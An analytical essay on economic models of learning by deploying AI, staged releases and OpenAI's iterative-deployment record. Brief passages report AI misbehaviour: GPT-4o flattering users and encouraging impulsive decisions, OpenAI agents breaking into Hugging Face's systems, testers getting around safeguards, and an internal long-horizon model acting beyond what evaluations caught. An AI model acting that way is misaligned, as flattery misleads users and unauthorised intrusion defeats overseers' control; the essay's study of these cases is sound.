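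The best plan for an optimistic planner whose decision is irreversible differs greatly between the two kinds of learning. With a prior of 0.25 and a laboratory that always discovers a harm, the planner should wait for the laboratory's result, and the plan is worth 0.675. If only use can reveal the harm, the planner should start at once with 78% adoption, and the plan is worth 0.497. Gans's table lists both as "delay" because a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt in full. But the delay in the second case leaves out only 22% of the economy for one period, which is very different from the pause that the letter's signatories wanted.

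For a pessimistic planner facing an irreversible decision, "accelerate" is the right answer in only a few cases. In the example, these are priors between 0.333 and 0.375. Making the second period count nine times as much as the first, with no further chance to learn, raises the upper limit only to 0.396. When the decision was reversible, the same change raised it from 0.487 to 0.833. A long future makes the information more valuable, but it also increases the loss from committing if the news is bad.

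Economic Policy's summary is more confident. It acknowledges that irreversibility complicates the argument, but concludes that if a pause would teach nothing, "unless you are really worried there is no other option but to push forward". With the numbers used here, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 0.4 is already worried enough to refuse irreversible adoption. Gans's strong claim, that even a fairly pessimistic planner should press ahead, holds only if adoption is reversible as well as informative. He models only fully reversible and fully irreversible adoption, while most real technologies fall between the two.

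Gans also suggests that having more than two periods could help the pessimistic planner. A small first step might be worthwhile as the start of a longer series, because each quiet period would make the planner more confident about the next. He compares the cost of such a step to a laboratory's running costs. He does not work out this longer model, though, and the outcome would depend on how much of the commitment the planner had to make before reassuring evidence arrived.

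### Could a laboratory find the harms that matter?

Gans's model assumes that people can learn about AI's harms only by using it. He supports this premise with examples rather than measurements. He cites Matthew Spitzer and Eric Talley, who in 2014 similarly distinguished "analytical learning" from "field experimentation" in financial regulation.

He accepts that laboratories work well in many areas. Regulators screen drugs, medical treatments and physical products before sale, and the results are useful because the process under study stays much the same outside the laboratory. Existing testing rules may be enough for AI used in those areas. He expects laboratories to do worse when a system interacts with human behaviour, because people respond to it in different ways and adjust to one another's responses. Laboratory tests may reveal the direct effects but miss what economists call equilibrium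 effects, which appear only after everybody has adapted.

His example is generative AI in schools. It may make students' work harder to assess and so reduce their motivation, but over time it may give them new, personalised ways to learn. Researchers who observed only the first effect might delay a system that was harmless on balance. The opposite can happen with a social media algorithm, which may look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it.

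These examples support the claim that some harms appear only in real use, but they fit less well with the model's assumption that use reveals harms quickly enough to act on. Students may take years to adjust to AI, so a regulator who allowed full adoption to learn about its effects would have to accept years of possible damage before knowing the result. The model doesn't fix the length of a period, so it doesn't distinguish slow learning from fast learning. A long first period increases the possible damage from the experiment relative to the time left to use its lesson, so the planner should stop experimenting at a lower prior.

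Full adoption may also be a poor way to detect a harm, because researchers often find effects by comparing people who use something with people who do not. Gans assumes that full adoption always reveals the truth, but if every school introduced the same system in the same term, researchers could compare students only with those of earlier years, and much else changes from year to year. Graham-Tomasi points out that conservation can produce information, and schools that wait can similarly do so by giving researchers a comparison group.

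None of this restores Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that learning is equally fast with no adoption, because a comparison needs users as well as non-users. But it weakens the inference from "we have to use AI to learn about it" to "more use always means more learning", which the reversible model depends on. Gans himself considers better laboratory methods a promising aim for policy, because they may be the cheapest way to learn. An imperfect laboratory can also be worth more than conclusive evidence from deployment, since it produces evidence without exposing anyone.

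### Reducing the damage instead of learning about it

In Gans's basic model, the only response to bad news is to stop the technology. He also considers investments that would reduce any harm, such as cyber-security, social insurance for displaced workers and tools against misinformation. He proposes, for example, a digital library of historical records with tamper-proof time stamps, so that people could later recognise documents or photographs forged with AI.

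Such investments lower d, which makes early adoption less risky but also makes the information from it less valuable, because the worst outcome is less bad. At a prior of 0.3, with reversible adoption, cutting the damage from 3 to 2 halves the net loss and reduces the gain from learning from 0.54 to 0.27. Gans therefore concludes that damage control and learning by doing are substitutes.

He concludes that lower damage would reduce adoption in the reversible case, but his objective implies the opposite. Lower damage raises the first-period return by more than it reduces the discounted gain from learning. In the example, the value of full adoption rises from 0.73 to 1.03, and the highest prior at which the planner should adopt rises from 0.487 to 0.655. Preparing for harm therefore strengthens the overall case for using the technology, even though there is less to gain from learning about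 it that way.

The planner must also be able to act on what it learns. Gans points out that developers may concentrate on a few AI architectures and leave safer alternatives undeveloped. By the time a harm appears, the dominant architecture may have advanced so far that a regulator has no practical substitute. He suggests public funding for the neglected architectures. In the model, this funding makes adoption more reversible, which raises the value of what the planner learns from it.

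### Full adoption or small experiments

Gans lists several things his model leaves out. It has a single planner, so it shows what policy should aim for but not what competing firms would do on their own. It also has a single government, whereas in practice each country can learn from what happens in others. That gives every country a reason to let others deploy AI first, so Gans expects too little learning. He also sets aside the danger that AI concentrates economic and political power, because he doubts that a government could learn from either a laboratory or a market trial how to prevent it.

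The model also does not support gradual adoption in the reversible case. The best policy there is full adoption or none, because the chance of discovering a harm and the damage from exposure both rise in proportion to use. Once adoption is high enough for finding no harm to be persuasive evidence of safety, each further unit is equally worthwhile. In the irreversible case, partial adoption can be best, but not at low levels. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best level is either zero or at least 0.41, whatever the benefit and the damage.

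Yet in a commentary for a general audience, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) called for "more small-scale experiments with AI", so that people could identify harms while they could still limit them. He also recommended institutional reforms to make adoption easier to reverse. Only the second proposal follows directly from his model, since reversibility makes an experiment easier to abandon. A planner who expects early adoption to bring a net loss would prefer a small experiment only if it revealed more than a proportional share of the information. Freeman assumed this when he supposed that any development, however small, would settle the question. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the answer then depends on how quickly the returns from further development diminish.

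## How much deployment it takes to learn

How quickly those returns diminish depends on how people discover a harm. Gans assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the level of adoption. This fits a harm that would appear in only one place, such as a single industry that nobody can name in advance, because releasing a system to half the economy gives a 50% chance of including that industry. But many harms could affect any user. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the first few thousand users make it much more likely that somebody notices, and the last few thousand add little to that chance.

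Suppose each user has the same small chance of meeting the harm and reporting it, independently of everyone else. The chance that a first release of size x detects the harm is then

1 − exp(−kx),

where k is the average number of reports that a full release would produce in the first period if the technology is harmful.

### A pilot in the running example

In Gans's model, when the prior probability of harm is 0.4 and the planner can withdraw without penalty, the best choice is a full release, which is worth 0.34. The table compares his detection rule with the new one, with k set to 20 and everything else unchanged. The right-hand columns are new calculations from his model and do not appear in his paper.

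| Size of first release | Chance of detection, Gans's rule | Value of the plan | Chance of detection, k = 20 | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | −0.002 | 18% | −0.002 |
| 5% | 5% | −0.01 | 63% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.02 | 86% | 0.42 |
| 21% | 21% | −0.04 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.08 | over 99% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.34 | over 99% | 0.34 |

The best first release is now about a fifth of full scale. Each extra unit of use adds 0.2 to the planner's expected losses. It also raises the chance of detection, at a rate of 20 × exp(−20x), and certain detection is worth 0.72 (0.9 × 0.4 × 2). The marginal gain equals the marginal loss at x = 0.21. The plan is then worth 0.49, not far below the 0.54 the planner could expect if the truth came out without any use.

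A very small pilot is still a waste. If it is below about 1.4% of full scale, the probability of harm would be above one third even after a quiet first period, so the planner would stop whatever happened.

The value k = 20 is only an illustration. If a full release would produce 100 reports, the best pilot covers 6% of users, and if it would produce five, the best pilot covers 58%. If it would produce fewer than about two, the planner again chooses between a full release and none.

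The detection rule matters even more when nobody can reverse adoption. Under Gans's rule, a planner with a prior of 0.4 should not start. With k = 20, the same planner should release the system to 13% of users, because the pilot almost always reveals any harm while the other 87% can still avoid it. This plan is worth 0.37. At a prior of 0.25, switching from Gans's rule to k = 20 lowers the best first release from 78% to 18% of users and raises its value from 0.50 to 0.63. A planner who expects an immediate gain and can withdraw freely should still release in full.

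So the small-scale experiments that Gans recommended in his commentary can be the best policy in his model if detection rises steeply at first. He also wanted researchers to keep watching for consequences as they appeared, which helps because k includes only the harms that somebody notices and reports.

### Waiting for evidence from people who have already adopted

The simplest staged release is one pilot followed by one decision, but *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) allows any number of steps. In its model, many small agents each choose when, if ever, to adopt a technology that is either good or bad, and adoption is irreversible. Adopters then continuously produce noisy public evidence. If q is the share of agents who have adopted and σ measures the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is √q/σ. Evidence accumulates at a rate proportional to the square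 of this ratio, so 10% of the agents produce as much evidence in ten years as all of them would in one.

Each new adoption speeds up everyone's later learning, which is a reason to expand. But existing adopters keep producing evidence, so a planner who delays the next adoption can decide on it with better information. This reason for delay exists only because learning is gradual. If adopters produced all their evidence at the moment they adopted, the planner would learn nothing by waiting.

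Under the best policy, adoption grows whenever confidence that the technology is good reaches a required level, and stops whenever confidence falls below it. The required level rises as adoption grows. At low confidence, the planner adopts more than a planner who could not learn, accepting some expected losses early on because many uncommitted people can use the results. At high confidence, the planner adopts less than a planner who could not learn, because fewer people remain who could benefit from faster learning, and they gain by waiting for more proof. If the technology is good, average adoption follows an S-shaped path, slow at first, then faster, then slow again.

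Clearer evidence makes the planner bolder at the start and more cautious near the end. It makes people who decide for themselves more cautious throughout, since they ignore what others would learn from them. In one of the paper's numerical examples, once half the agents have adopted, the formula for individual decisions requires 92% confidence, compared with 50% if nobody could learn anything. If confidence starts too low for anyone to adopt, no evidence arrives and the technology stays unused, even if it is good.

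A bad technology can also pass these thresholds through a run of lucky evidence. Laiho and colleagues show that the probability of this equals the starting odds that the technology is good divided by the odds at the threshold. In the running example, the planner starts with 60% confidence, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If expansion requires 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, a harmful technology has a one in six chance of eventually getting through. Requiring 99% confidence cuts that chance to 1.5%, but a harmless technology then has to wait longer.

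The paper assumes that adoption is irreversible. Its authors expect many of the qualitative results to hold if adoption is partly reversible, but they leave that case for later work. For AI, the assumption that every adopter starts producing evidence immediately is more doubtful, because some harms are rare and others take a long time to appear.

### Rare harms

Statisticians use a "rule of three" to judge how large a trial must be to find a rare harm. If the harm affects one user in N, a trial of 3N users has a 95% chance of including at least one case, because the chance of no cases is exp(−3), or about 0.05. Finding a one-in-a-thousand harm therefore takes 3,000 users, and finding a one-in-a-million harm takes 3 million.

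By the same rule, if 10,000 people use a system and none are harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. OpenAI's product lead for ChatGPT told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, that the service had reached 1.2 billion weekly users. At that scale, 3 in 10,000 would be 360,000 people.

Three million people are a quarter of one percent of ChatGPT's users, so a developer that large could in principle find a one-in-a-million harm with a small fraction of a full release. For a developer with fewer than 3 million users, even a full release would probably be too small to find it.

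All this assumes that people recognise and report each case. If only one in ten victims reports the harm, the pilot has to be ten times as large. It has to be far larger still if the harm resembles something that happens anyway. Suppose an illness already affects one person in 10,000 over the course of a trial, and the system causes one extra case per million users. Among 3 million users there would be about 300 ordinary cases, give or take 17, and the three extra ones would be too few to notice. Even if investigators knew the ordinary rate exactly, they would need about 1.1 billion users to have a 95% chance of noticing the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

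That calculation is a reason to examine cases closely rather than release the system widely. If investigators can trace a case to the system, for example from a record of what it told the patient, they may need millions of users instead of a billion.

### Slow harms

A developer can make up for a short trial by adding users if the harm can occur at any moment of use. But a six-month trial won't reveal a harm that takes two years to develop, however many users it includes, and the number of people exposed can grow greatly before the harm appears.

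ChatGPT's growth gives a sense of the scale. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September and October 2026, according to OpenAI figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* says that OpenAI passed 1 billion in August and reported 1.2 billion by late September.

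Suppose regular use causes a harm that takes two years to show. By October 2026, it could have appeared in roughly the 250 million people who were using ChatGPT two years earlier, which is about a fifth of the current number of users. The other four fifths would have started before anyone could have warned them. If the harm took one year to show, about two thirds of the current number would have used the service long enough for it to appear. If it took three years, only about 8% would have. These shares are rough because weekly counts don't track individuals and some early users will have left.

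AI companies replace their models in less than two years, so if a developer ran a two-year pilot before general release, the results would describe a system that few people still used. Some of the lessons would apply to newer models. If pupils who rely on a chatbot for two years write worse essays, a newer chatbot will probably have the same effect. But if a particular model tends to give bad advice on drug doses, its replacement may not.

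Long delays also make the absence of visible harm hard to interpret. Laiho and colleagues point to a 2023 model by Matti Liski and François Salanié, in which a growing stock triggers a catastrophe once it passes an unknown level, but only after a random delay. The stock may therefore have already passed that level while everything still looks normal to the decision-maker.

The examples in Gans's commentary raise a difficulty for his proposal. He mentions Thomas Midgley, whose leaded petrol caused lead poisoning and whose refrigerant Freon released chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. He also mentions the worry that social media is harming children's mental health. A small experiment with Freon would have shown that it was a good refrigerant. But the damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount released worldwide, and a trial of a few thousand refrigerators would have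 released too little to have a measurable effect. An experiment with social media might have revealed any harm to children, but only if it had lasted long enough for them to grow up with it.

### When the harm is to a whole system

Some possible harms of AI, like the damage refrigerants did to the ozone layer, can't be detected by studying a single place where the technology is used. A trial in one classroom can show whether pupils who use a chatbot learn less algebra, but not what happens when every pupil in the country has one, universities no longer trust written applications and employers no longer trust grades. Similarly, an employer can quickly measure whether a system does a clerk's work, but whether displaced clerks find other jobs depends on how many other employers are cutting clerks at the same time.

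In the running example, suppose that a harm stays hidden until 60% of the economy uses the technology and then becomes obvious. If the planner runs a pilot with a fifth of the economy, it loses 0.04 and learns nothing. The smallest informative release covers 60% of the economy, and it is worth 0.42 if the planner is free to withdraw the technology. So the planner should still go ahead, but on a much larger scale than a pilot.

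The planner could also misread a quiet pilot. If they believed that detection followed the steep curve with k = 20, they would conclude from a quiet 21% release that the probability of harm had fallen from 40% to about 1%. But if the harm is the hidden kind, the probability is still 40%, and the full release that follows has an expected loss.

Concentrating the pilot in a few places is a partial remedy. A developer who gives a system to 1% of pupils spread across a country learns about individual pupils. If the 1% instead consists of every pupil in a few districts, researchers can also see how teachers change their homework, how schools change their exams and how pupils respond to each other, using the rest of the country as a comparison group. But the effective sample is smaller, because ten districts provide only ten observations of how a district adapts, no matter how many pupils they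 contain.

Regional trials work better for schools than for jobs. A school district is partly self-contained, but workers commute and move, and firms in one town compete with firms elsewhere. If companies in one region adopt AI and grow at the expense of companies outside it, employment in the trial region could rise even if the same technology would reduce employment once everyone had it.

### Staged release in 2026

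Developers have released models in stages since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety rules. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber functions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was trying to help companies prevent attacks without helping attackers.

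OpenAI moved much faster with the rest of the model. It gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout* reports that when many of them were still waiting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy rollout", and the company offered subscribers extra usage for every day without access. Users on the Free and Go plans did not get access at this stage, according to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a separate model for security work, which the company offered to what it calls trusted defenders.

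Google began more narrowly with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. Its first outside users came through Fairwind, a programme that vets organisations and admits only approved teams (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. In Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, says that starting this way gave Google "more confidence" and put a model with strong cyber defences into defenders' hands early. Two weeks later, Google opened Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers, but still not to free users (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*).

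Doshi's second reason for a restricted first stage is that defenders who get a model early can repair their software before attackers have anything similar. This makes the later, wider release less dangerous, which in Gans's model amounts to lowering the damage d. The restricted stage may therefore be worthwhile even if Google learns nothing from it.

Stages of a few days or two weeks can reveal only some harms. Skilled testers may have time to find ways around a model's safeguards, and engineers to notice that it takes actions nobody authorised, but such stages are too short to reveal harms that build up over months. OpenAI's offer of compensation also shows that a company may find it hard to prolong a stage once customers have paid and expect access.

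### What a small, selected group can reveal

The rule of three assumes that the people in the pilot resemble later users. Vetted security teams don't resemble them, which is an advantage for some questions. A few hundred experts who attack software for a living will learn more about a model's hacking ability in a week than a million people asking it for recipes would. Each expert therefore counts as many ordinary users in the pilot calculation, and the chance of detecting that harm rises very quickly as experts are added.

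For other harms, adding more vetted users reveals little. If one member of the public in 1,000 would try to use a system for fraud, a random group of 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A vetted group of 30,000 might include none, because vetting is meant to keep such people out. Experts also won't show how often a trusting user acts on a confident mistake, since they are the people most likely to spot it. Google's staff are a larger group, and Voice of Sikkim relays the company's statement that thousands of them were already using Argon. If 3,000 employees used it as the public does, a harm to one user in 1,000 would probably have come up, but employees use it mainly for work and know what it is.

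Adding more experts to a trial doesn't solve the problem of learning about general use. For that, a developer also needs a small sample of general users, perhaps chosen by lottery from those who apply. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a sandbox before deciding on public release. The value of that trial would also depend on who took part.

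Paying customers are a step towards general users. ChatGPT has more than 100 million, according to IT之家, which is over thirty times the number needed to find a one-in-a-million harm. But many use it through an employer, and probably few are children or people who can't afford a subscription. If those groups are more vulnerable, a period with few reports of harm among subscribers will make a system look safer than it is.

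With Astra, the groups also used different versions of the product. The testers had its full cyber functions, while paying users got a version without the most advanced of them. OpenAI can therefore learn little from paying users about what the public would do with those functions, or from testers about how well the restrictions hold up against people who want to get around them. If OpenAI ever offered the full functions to everyone, it would be combining a product and a group of users that it had never tried together.

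## The developers' case for gradual deployment, and its record

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is to release successively more capable systems and use what it learns from each to make the next safer. One reason it gives is that it expects each wider release to bring surprises. It set out the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a few months after launching ChatGPT. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) It restated the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) and again in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after a new model had misbehaved inside the company.

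### Four premises

The argument for gradual deployment depends on four premises: that deployment reveals problems that tests miss, that people and institutions adapt only to what they have experienced, that progress is continuous enough for the lessons of one system to apply to the next, and that the stakes are still low enough for developers' mistakes to be tolerable.

Each premise has a counterpart in Gans's model. If tests could find every harm, nobody would need to deploy a system to learn about it. Adaptation and low stakes keep the damage d small, and the planner has more time to use lessons that carry forward.

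OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do. An AI safety researcher with no ties to the company had made a similar point to Fortune (2025) after OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 and gave less weight to persuasion and deception. He said such risks are hard to evaluate before deployment, and thought it reasonable to deal with them through the terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake. Both reactions are understandable, because a developer can respond to a weak test by watching users more closely or by dropping the test.

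The claim about institutions is too strong if it means that they adapt only to experience. Drug regulators demand trials before anyone can buy a medicine, although the United States began to require proof of safety only in 1938, after a medicine had killed more than 100 people. OpenAI made a milder claim in 2023, that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adjust the economy and write rules. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy now, because governments seldom give up powers once they have them (quoted in Willison, 2024). In Arrow and Fisher's terms, he treats regulation as the irreversible step.

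OpenAI's behaviour fits the premise fairly well. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company then moved 25% of its production engineers to security work, as reported in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. People had warned for years that AI might behave this way, but OpenAI reassigned the engineers only after the break-in.

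Continuity matters because developers replace their models quickly. In 2025, OpenAI described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. In the running example, reversible full deployment loses an expected 0.2 in the first period and earns an expected 0.54 in the second, as long as the same system stays in use. Suppose instead that a new system replaces it, and that the lesson applies to the new system with probability t. If the lesson doesn't apply, the planner again faces a 0.4 probability of harm and refuses to deploy. The plan is therefore worth an expected −0.2 + 0.54t, which is positive only if t is above 0.37.

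OpenAI calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ little, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions. Nolan (2025) reports his remarks in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

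OpenAI has qualified the premise about low stakes from the start. In 2023, the company wanted society to work out what it wants from AI "while the stakes are relatively low", and hoped that deploying weaker versions first would reduce the number of situations with only one chance to succeed. It added that the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans. By 2025, OpenAI was listing alternatives for a system too risky to release normally, such as confining the system to controlled settings or trusted users, or releasing only tools the system had developed.

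Sam Altman now separates ordinary harms from catastrophic ones. In October 2026, he argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). But he said that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable (Mint, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*). In the same interview, he spoke of "a new era" in which successive models improve faster and gain more consequential abilities. If he is right, there is less reason than in 2023 to assume that each model will differ only slightly from the last and that the stakes will be low.

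These two premises are also in tension, because developers can learn with the least risk from weak systems, which are the least like the systems people fear.

### Would holding back lead to a larger jump?

Proponents of gradual deployment also argue that capability withheld today arrives later in one large jump. They call the gap between what developers have built and what the public has used an "overhang". OpenAI prefers a gradual transition to a sudden one for similar reasons.

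Suppose AI improves by one step a year, and the disruption from a release grows with the square of the jump in capability, because people adjust to small changes more easily than to large ones. Four yearly releases then cause 4 units of disruption in total, while a single release after four years causes 16. If disruption were proportional to the jump, both policies would cause 4 units.

The example assumes that AI improves at the same pace whether or not developers release anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He describes the release of ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that massively increased the use of language models, interest in them and spending on them. If AI improved by only half a step a year without releases, the jump after four years would be two steps and would cause 4 units of disruption, the same as gradual deployment.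 So the overhang argument is strongest when releases have little effect on the speed of research. Their effect may be smaller now, when companies have already committed huge sums, than it was in 2022.

One company can't create much of an overhang by holding back alone, unless it is far ahead, because its rivals will release similar systems. The overhang argument concerns finished systems that developers don't release. If they delay training instead, there is no finished system to release later. Chips and research ideas can still accumulate during the delay and make the next training run a bigger step than it would have been, though it is hard to say how much bigger.

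### Brundage's objection

In 2025, OpenAI used its handling of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, as an example of an approach it had outgrown. The company wrote that if AGI were going to arrive suddenly, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", as it had treated GPT-2. Mowshowitz quotes the harsher wording OpenAI first published, which called the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power.

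Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that GPT-2's staged release, with lessons shared at each step, was fully consistent with iterative deployment and was not based on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. He also objected to the burden of proof he saw in the passage. Nolan reports that he felt OpenAI was dismissing concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called a "very dangerous mentality" for advanced AI.

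The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the history. He was a lead author of OpenAI's own report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The report explains that releasing the models in stages left time for risk analysis, and that findings from the smaller models would be used to decide what to do with the larger ones. Iterative deployment follows the same reasoning, although OpenAI contrasted it with the staged release six years later.

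Brundage accepted that releasing GPT-2 at once would probably have done no harm, but said this did not make immediate release responsible given what was known at the time. The distinction is sound, because someone who waits when there is a 40% chance of harm will find six times in ten that the technology was harmless, and waiting may still have been right.

The running example illustrates Brundage's point about the burden of proof. Even with free withdrawal, it supported release only when the probability of harm was below 49% for two periods, or 83% for an indefinite future. A developer that held back only when it was 90% sure of harm would therefore release some systems that even the most favourable version of Gans's model would reject. OpenAI didn't state such a rule, and Brundage was describing the impression that one passage gave him.

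### GPT-2: mostly learning from research

Most of the evidence on iterative deployment comes from OpenAI, which chose what to publish about its own releases and how to explain it. Developers also cannot report harms they never noticed, so the published cases can show that deployment sometimes reveals problems, but not what share of problems it reveals.

GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to about 1.5 billion. OpenAI staggered the release because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It published the smallest version in February 2019, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November.

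OpenAI learned a good deal in those nine months, though much of it came from studies of text that OpenAI had generated with the models, or from partners who had restricted access. Researchers at Cornell University showed people GPT-2's most readable fake news articles. Participants found those from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two largest models about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up study without hand-picked samples found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology.

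OpenAI also measured how well software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A better detector later reached about 95% for the largest. None of this required releasing the model being studied to the public. In Gans's terms it was mostly lab learning, and the staged release gave OpenAI time to do it.

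The evidence from public use was about misuse, and it was reassuring but weak. OpenAI monitored forums where people might plan to use the model for disinformation or spam. It found some discussion, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that sophisticated groups, such as those working for governments, are much harder to observe. If monitors had a 30% chance of seeing serious misuse when it was happening, finding none would lower the probability of harm in the running example only from 40% to 32%.

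The main change was in OpenAI's willingness to release the larger models. People had also found beneficial uses for the released models, including tools that complete computer code and correct grammar. But OpenAI could not take back a model after publishing it, so what it learned at each stage could inform only the next one.

Other people limited how much time the company could gain from a staged release. Students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published a similar model before the staged release ended. Leaks can end a staged release even sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

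OpenAI also negotiated access with each research partner. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed letting a neutral board decide who gets access, which would bring in a wider range of users. Auditors would also have less reason to fear losing early access if they published unflattering results.

### GPT-3: misuse that nobody had planned for

From June 2020, outside developers could use GPT-3 only through an interface to OpenAI's computers, so the company could watch what they did and cut off their access. Almost two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) claimed that deployment had taught the company far more about misuse than research alone could have.

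The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. It stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, and their purposes were much more varied than it had expected. Some were promoting dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies.

OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers as a safeguard, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. When it tried longer answers with a small number of customers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts, which can spread misleading content or make it look popular, were the greater danger.

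The company responded with new ways to measure offensive language and new software to detect forbidden content. It used both to clean the data for later models, so some lessons carried forward. It doesn't say how soon it noticed each kind of misuse, but it admits it was slow where it had no clear policy.

A tester could have asked GPT-3 to advertise a fake cure and seen that it would, but couldn't have learned how many customers would want such advertisements. GPT-3's release is therefore good evidence that use reveals demand, which tests of a model's abilities don't measure. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's comparison of deployment with research, because people who fight e-mail spam, for example, might have predicted the medical advertisements if anyone had asked them what spammers would do with GPT-3.

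"Hundreds" is also hard to interpret without the total number of users, and OpenAI gave no rates. After nearly two years of deployment, OpenAI had seen local effects on jobs, such as faster copywriting that sometimes displaced workers, but said it lacked a good understanding of the net effect, which is one of the things Gans expects deployment to reveal.

### GPT-4o: the trial that gave the wrong answer

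On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday 27 April, days after releasing the update, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread user reports of the flattery before the withdrawal. Withdrawing the days-old update was far easier than retiring GPT-4o was later.

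The events before the release make this look less like iterative deployment working as intended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had run its usual tests, with good results, and had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had people researching related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

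A test could therefore have shown the problem, and OpenAI started adding one afterwards. The experts had already noticed signs of it without a test. The small deployment was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger sample would not have helped. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in training when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that shaped the model. It believes this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

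This case shows that a trial with many users can still produce almost no reports (k in the earlier pilot calculations) if the developer records the wrong thing. The full release succeeded where the trial had failed because people could complain publicly in their own words.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when its measurements looked good, and to consider an extra testing phase for volunteers. It also learned how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which a test of the model could not have shown.

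The programmer Simon Willison called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which he compared to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison (2025)). But both explanations concern a fault that users could see in a single conversation. If months of milder flattery make some people more dependent or more deluded, three days of use would not have revealed it.

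### The long-horizon model: a small group finds a new kind of failure

In July 2026, OpenAI described a case that involved no public release. The company had built a model to work alone for long periods and had used it to disprove a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group inside the company then used the model under monitoring, and the model did things that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

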